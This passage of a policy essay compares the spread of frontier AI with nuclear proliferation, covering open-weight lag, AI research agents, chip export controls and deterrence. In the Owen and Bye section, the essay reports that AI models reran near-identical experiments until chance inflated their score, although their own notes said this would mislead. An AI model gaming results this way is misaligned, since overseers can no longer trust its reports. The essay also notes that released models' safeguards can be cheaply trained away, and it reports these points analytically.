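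It is unclear whether open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Mozilla found that the length of task open-weight models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If those rates lasted, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. But Epoch AI found that the average lag had risen slightly, from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

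### What a lag in months reveals

A lag of a few months suggests that no single laboratory depends on a skill that others can't acquire or do without. If frontier training required a skill that only a few people at Anthropic or OpenAI had, Moonshot should not have been able to match a leading model's score 64 days later.

Moonshot and the developer of Fable 5.1 were working in parallel, so the 64-day lag shows how far apart they were, not how long either would need to build such a model from nothing. When Fable 5.1 came out, Moonshot already had a very large model, an experienced team and working software. K3.1 Pro used the same base as Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released in July, and differed mainly in its post-training.

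The lag is also a poor measure of a team's accumulated skill, as DeepSeek's models show. V3, released in December 2024, was nearly ten months behind, the widest gap that *How far behind is open-source AI?* records. R1 came out the next month and, by Raschka's measure, was only 130 days behind. The two figures come from different indices, but DeepSeek's engineers can't have become twice as skilled in a month. They built R1 by adding one powerful method, reinforcement learning for reasoning, to V3's base model.

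Money and compute aren't a complete explanation either. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies, released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026. Raschka put it 175 days behind, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release. Amazon presumably had access to more compute than Moonshot, so the difference might reflect skill, including tacit skill. It might also reflect priorities, distillation or the choice of a smaller model, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the lag alone.

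The published lag figures also describe only the best open-weight team at each date, so they leave out nearly everyone who is far behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracked 324 open-weight models, and only 23 of them improved on every earlier one. Many of the others were probably not meant to, since developers often want a small, cheap model. A government or company with no experienced staff might take years, as Libya's nuclear programme did, or might hire a few of the right people and catch up quickly.

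In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects the long-run gap between open and closed models to depend more on money than on ability, because revenue from AI pays for the next round of investment. An earlier Interconnects article describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" while closed ones keep making new tasks possible. On this view, developers of open models know roughly what to do but can't always afford to do it first. That is plausible for Moonshot, but it assumes that the know-how keeps spreading. Laboratories could make that harder by publishing less and guarding their models' outputs.

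### Can AI supply the research skill?

Copying a model's weights doesn't yet give someone the ability to build its successor. That would change if models could do AI research on their own, because a downloaded model could then do much of the work of the research team that the copier lacks. Two experiments in 2026 tested how close AI had come to doing this research on its own.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each to an agent, a model that can use a computer and work through many steps without help. The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web, but couldn't look up the answer because nobody had published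 it. The original researchers graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature. Humans helped almost entirely with logistics. Of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction, nine wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

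Their judgement was much worse. Both agents began with ideas similar to the original researchers' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers kept recommending rejection, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have reconsidered the research. The reviews included the faults that the human experts thought most serious, but the agents gave them about the same weight as the many minor ones.

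One would expect this kind of failure if research depends on tacit knowledge. The agents had a written list of what was wrong but didn't recognise which items mattered. Collins's laser builders had a similar problem, since even those with working lasers often couldn't tell which details were essential. But two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that an AI had written the work. The original researchers had also spent months on their projects. A capable human newcomer with six days might have failed too, but would probably have used more of the budget.

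Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new post-training technique. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. With this technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

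Neither model came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower, and allowing for that reduced the figure to 15 per cent. It seems to have got even this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one run scored better by chance, although they had written in their working notes that this would inflate the result. A laboratory using them would therefore have had to check all their work.

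Owen and Bye's follow-up tests reveal more about tacit knowledge. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it after several bad results. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the written method wasn't enough for these models. Only a test of a human team working from the same paper, with the same limits, would show whether the paper left out something its authors knew.

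These results are already becoming dated, because the two experiments used models that their makers have since replaced. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. But newer models are still not dependable substitutes for skilled staff, at least at Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including the two with the highest scores on its index, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

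## Which of the factors that slowed nuclear spread apply to frontier AI?

Advanced chips limit AI development somewhat as fissile material limits a weapons programme, and American export controls have kept China's developers short of them. But the bomb stayed rare mainly because most governments that could build it didn't want it enough, whereas nearly every government and large company wants AI. A handful of developers could still stay ahead for years, but once one of them reaches a given level of ability, AI that capable will probably spread much further than the bomb did.

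### The argument that frontier AI must spread

The case for expecting frontier AI to spread widely has four parts. Developers can't keep their methods secret for long. Reaching a given level of ability costs less each year. Governments, companies and criminals all want what the models can do. Nobody can stop them from getting it, because a model is a file that anyone can copy.

Forecasters made much the same argument about nuclear weapons around 1960, when Denis Healey claimed that countries able to build them always did. They greatly overestimated how many countries would do so, but some of their premises were sound.

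Nuclear methods did leak, through Soviet spies, the Smyth Report and A. Q. Khan's network. The leaks saved later programmes some wrong turns, but those programmes still had to do most of the work. AI methods probably leak at least as easily. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the key ideas would leak even under security as tight as that of Los Alamos, and that rival teams would stay close behind. A finished AI model can also leak, which saves the recipient the rest of the work.

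The cost of a bomb also fell, at least for enrichment, but cost was a poor predictor of which countries would build one. Pakistan built one despite being much poorer than Sweden, which didn't.

The forecasts' mistaken premise was that many governments wanted the bomb. In 1975 the CIA wrote that there was no hope of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but only four states have built them since. Pressure and controls stopped or delayed several others, so a technology can spread slowly even when well-informed people think it can't be controlled.

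The argument for AI also depends on what "frontier AI" means. Matching the best current model is harder for a newcomer than matching the best model of 2024, because the leading developers keep improving theirs. This difference mattered much less for the bomb, because even a crude, outdated one changes how other governments treat its owner. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the value of the bomb as binary and that of AI as continuous. A two-year-old model is still useful to a country, but it gives no lasting advantage over a rival with a new one.

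Governments that fear losing a military or economic race care about the moving frontier. A fixed level of capability matters more if the fear is that criminals will get a model good enough to attack hospitals' computers. By then, though, defenders may have had better models for some time and used them to fix the weaknesses.

### A worked example on cost

McNamara told Kennedy that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. The comparable figure for AI is the halving time that Kembery cites for the compute a given ability needs, 8.4 months with a range of five to thirteen. If C₀ is the cost today and h is the halving time in months, the cost after t months is

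C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

The table starts with a model whose final training run costs $100 million in computing today and shows what a run for an equally capable model would cost in five years.

| Assumption | Fall in cost | Cost afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McNamara's smaller factor | 2-fold | $50 million |
| McNamara's larger factor | 5-fold | $20 million |
| AI, halving every 13 months | About 24-fold | About $4 million |
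| AI, halving every 8.4 months | About 141-fold | About $710,000 |
| AI, halving every 5 months | About 4,100-fold | About $24,000 |

On the middle estimate, the cost of AI falls by McNamara's largest factor in about twenty months. If the cost of a minimal bomb programme had fallen at that rate from 1963, it would have dropped from around $160 million to little more than $1 million by 1968.

The calculation assumes that the trend lasts another five years and that newcomers can learn the better methods, which they can't if developers stop publishing and prevent leaks. It also assumes that a rate measured on language ability holds for other abilities, such as carrying out long tasks. It holds the price of computing constant, so cheaper chips would make the cost fall faster. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which may fall in cost much more slowly than the final training run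 and could make up most of a newcomer's total cost.

None of this makes it cheaper to match the frontier, because the leaders use the better methods too. If they only double their spending on their largest run each year, that run will cost $3.2 billion after five years, while reaching the old level of ability will cost less than $1 million. Fewer organisations might then be able to afford the frontier, even as thousands can afford the old level.

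### What the nuclear analogy is good for

Much of the literature comparing AI with nuclear weapons is about policy. Hatz sorts 43 works into four groups, covering the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. She argues that many uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be alike, in reply to critics who often object that they are too different to compare. For example, deterrence theory gives analysts precise terms for rivalry, even where AI rivalry works differently. Past failures can also serve as warnings. One is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Ambitious proposals for AI are also easier to discuss because statesmen once took such plans seriously.

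This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. But the bomb's slow spread doesn't let us forecast the same for AI unless the causes that slowed the bomb affect AI too. Hatz's sample also leans towards people who find the comparison useful, because she included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI.

By her account, proposals for limiting the spread of AI concentrate on controlling its inputs, above all chips. They draw on the supply-side measures used against nuclear proliferation, such as export controls and the guarding of fissile material. A policy that copies only these measures leaves out whatever made so many capable governments hold back from building nuclear weapons.

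### Chips and fissile material

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, make the fullest recent case for treating AI as a proliferation problem. They fear that AI systems able to hack or do a virologist's work would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. They want governments to guard advanced chips much as they guard enriched uranium, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse into the models.

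Chips are at least a physical bottleneck. In *AI and the A-bomb*, a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* essay otherwise sceptical of the analogy, Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept that a large AI model, like a bomb, needs finite physical inputs. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch firm, ASML.

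AI Frontiers nevertheless concludes that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips, China can eventually learn to make its own, and better methods reduce the need for them. Other researchers Hatz covers compare the two technologies more cautiously. Girish Sastry and colleagues favour governing compute but point out that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and that releasing trained weights has no close nuclear parallel.

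Another difference is that the amount of fissile material needed for a first bomb hasn't shrunk by anything like the worked example's 141-fold in five years, so a state that lacks it stays unarmed. A developer with a fixed stock of chips, however, can train a better model every year. Chip controls can therefore keep a rival behind, but not below any particular level of ability for long.

### Export controls to late 2026

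The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the restrictions several times. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest change, gives the history. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a tiered worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. A 2026 rule in the Federal Register sets conditions for licensed sales to China. One condition is that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

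Chinese companies could also get computing power without importing anything. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies could still rent chips in data centres that others owned abroad. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes growing concern in November about rentals in Southeast Asia.

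A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence when an exporter knows that chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. BIS (2026) said the rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. It is too early to know whether the rule will work.

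The controls have clearly limited the quantity of computing power China can produce. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and each is less powerful. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combine these two gaps and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think export controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Cottier, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which is in Tennessee.

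They have also leaked a great deal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Trade statistics also support the suspicion of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

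Estimates of China's total AI computing power differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves out smuggled chips and found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the leading chips' computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and those that Chinese users rent abroad. It estimates the total at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14 per cent of the world total of 20 million that it quotes.

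By either count, China is short of chips, yet its best downloadable models have trailed the leading American models by months. Export controls evidently haven't kept a strong Chinese laboratory from building a model near the frontier. They may still have slowed it somewhat, as nobody knows how short the lag would have been with unlimited chips. They may also have hurt Chinese companies in ways that test scores don't measure, because a company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

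So AI Frontiers goes too far in writing that AI has no input others can be denied, since a 25-fold gap in production is substantial denial. The article is more convincing when it argues that export controls delay others and that the question is how to use the delay. Nuclear export controls also mostly caused delay, which was useful mainly where governments used it to press for something else.

The United States may not keep its policy steady enough to use the time well. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. American pressure on Pakistan weakened similarly when the war in Afghanistan took priority.

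### Skill

Lack of skill slowed nuclear programmes more often than it stopped them. It should also slow newcomers to frontier AI training, though several companies already have the skill and their staff can take it to other employers. Someone who downloads a trained model's weights doesn't need most of that skill, an advantage no buyer of nuclear equipment had.

Using a model well takes a different kind of skill. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy. A state's ability to absorb the technology often mattered more than its ability to invent it. The need to absorb AI could limit what many governments gain from a model, at least for a while, just as Libya gained little from the centrifuge parts it bought and left in unopened crates.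 It would hold back a small criminal group less, because such a group has no economy to reorganise.

### Demand

Low demand was the main reason nuclear weapons stayed rare, but it is the factor that limits AI the least. Sweden's government gave up nuclear weapons and lost very little that its voters wanted, whereas a government that gave up AI would lose software, medical research and much else. Even civilian demand for nuclear technology has stayed modest, since nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers.

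Nuclear weapons and AI models also have different builders. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments. The decision to build a bomb fell to a head of government, who had to weigh allies, enemies and voters. A company can train a model because it expects to make money, and if it holds back, a competitor may take its customers.

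But an organisation can want to use AI without wanting to train a frontier model, just as most companies that depend on software have never written an operating system. A firm that can rent an excellent model for a few thousand dollars has little reason to spend billions on its own, and a slightly older model is good enough for many tasks. Universal demand for AI is therefore compatible with a small number of frontier developers with many customers. The inevitability argument conflates the two kinds of demand. It is persuasive about use, but much less so about how many organisations will train the leading models.

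### Guarantees and access to other people's models

American security guarantees gave West Germany and Japan much of what they might have wanted from nuclear weapons. Paid access to a leading AI model could do something similar for a government that might otherwise build its own. Both arrangements depend on trust, because the provider can withdraw. A government that fears losing access in a crisis has a reason to support a national model, just as an ally that doubts its guarantee has a reason to consider nuclear weapons. The licences that the United States now requires for chip exports to Malaysia or Brazil may add to that fear, although Huawei makes too few chips to offer much of an alternative.

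Selling access to a model is an imperfect parallel to a security guarantee. The United States could protect Japan without giving it warheads, but a company that sells access gives customers the ability itself, along with answers they can use to train their own models through distillation.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out only five months after GPT-5 and nearly matched it with about an eleventh of the estimated computing power. If better methods halve the computing needed every 8.4 months, they alone would have taken about 29 months to save that much. OpenAI may have used more computing than it needed, and Moonshot may have been unusually efficient. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that followers gain a lot from the leaders' outputs, and restricting those outputs might slow followers more than a modest cut in their supply of chips.

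Governments can also try to restrict the models themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule would have placed certain model weights under export control. The November 2026 rule removed their export-control classification and tightened controls on chips. This matters for spread because a country that can't buy enough chips to train a model may need far fewer to run one. Klyman and Piliero warn that users can also cheaply remove a released model's safeguards by training it further.

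Some of the proposals in Hatz's review would trade access for restraint, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and coordinate to deny essential inputs to countries outside the group. The name comes from "Atoms for Peace", which helped train many of the people who later worked on weapons programmes. Sharing AI could have a similar side effect, because a data centre built for hospitals can also train other models.

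### Detection

A nuclear test is hard to hide. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet explosion, though some officials in Washington still didn't want to believe that their monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute essay expresses doubt that anything comparable will reveal when a rival's AI passes an important threshold. It cites the surprise over DeepSeek's cheap and capable models as evidence that outsiders can misjudge a competitor's progress.

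Large data centres are easier to find than a breakthrough. Hatz reports that Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms control, thinks verification could be manageable for AI if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Monitoring hardware might reveal who has the machines for a frontier training run, but it would reveal much less about what they are training. Inspectors searching for a copy of finished weights could look only for a few racks of ordinary-looking servers.

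Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology was easier to inspect than AI because it has a sharp line between civil and military use. They overstate how sharp the line is, since states such as Japan run civilian plants that could also serve a weapons programme. But inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium. They have no comparable measurement to distinguish a model that helps design medicines from one that helps design poisons, and the same model may do both.

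### Treaties and great-power cooperation

The two superpowers that sponsored the Non-Proliferation Treaty were enemies, but both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including their own allies. Benjamin Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other. He thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

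The United States and China are the obvious sponsors of an AI treaty. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the two countries control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, which they consider enough to decide what controls advanced AI should have. But the main American controls target China, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, whereas neither superpower was giving away nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A joint effort to limit AI would require China to restrain some of its most successful exporters and the United States to offer something in return, probably chips.

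Hiroshima also gave governments a common idea of the danger, and AI has had no comparable event. Klyman and Piliero therefore suggest agreements on conduct. They point to the 2015 promise by Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, and to the American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which limited dangerous manoeuvres without limiting ships. AI Frontiers similarly prefers standards bodies of the kind that govern aviation and telecommunications. Such measures might make widespread AI less dangerous, but they wouldn't limit its spread.

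### Coercion

American threats worked best on governments that depended on American protection or trade, and Washington has similar leverage over companies that need its chips. Under the November rule, a data centre already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a licence to keep doing so, or it may "face future export restrictions". An operator in Singapore or Malaysia that expects to need more Nvidia chips has good reason to comply. China's own developers have less to lose because they already get few chips legally. In this respect they resemble North Korea or Iran more than South Korea.

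The threat of force could also slow the spread of frontier AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction. They expect rival powers to be able to sabotage each other's largest AI projects, so the threat of sabotage could deter any one of them from trying to use superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work) to dominate the others. A frontier data centre is large, expensive and difficult to replace quickly, so its owner has some reason to take the threat seriously.

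The nuclear record suggests two difficulties with sabotage. Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor in 1981 was followed by a larger and better-hidden programme, and an AI developer under threat might likewise spread its work across many sites. An attacker also has to know when a rival is getting close. Governments have misjudged this even with reactors they could photograph, and the Modern War Institute essay gives good reasons to expect them to do worse with AI. Sabotage might still delay a bid for superintelligence, where a few months could matter a lot, but it would do nothing about a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

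The table separates newcomers trying to match the frontier as it advances from those content to reach today's level later. Its ratings are judgements based on evidence up to late 2026.

| Factor | Effect on the spread of the bomb | Matching the AI frontier | Reaching a fixed AI level later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fissile material, or compute | Large: the most expensive part, and controls delayed it | Fairly strong, despite smuggling and renting | Weak, as less compute is needed each year |
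| Tacit skill | Caused delays, seldom decisive | Moderate: several companies have it and others could hire it | Very weak where weights are public |
| Low demand | Probably the largest | Moderate: many want to use AI, few need to train the best model | Almost none |
| Guarantees, or access to others' models | Large for American allies | Mixed: access lessens the need to build but helps imitators | Speeds up the spread |
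| Detection | Useful, with some serious misses | Moderate for data centres, weak for what they train | Very weak |
| Treaties and great-power cooperation | Some, hard to separate from low demand | Little so far | Little so far |
| Coercion | Strong against dependent allies, unreliable against enemies | Moderate against firms that need American chips, weaker against China | Very weak once copies are public |
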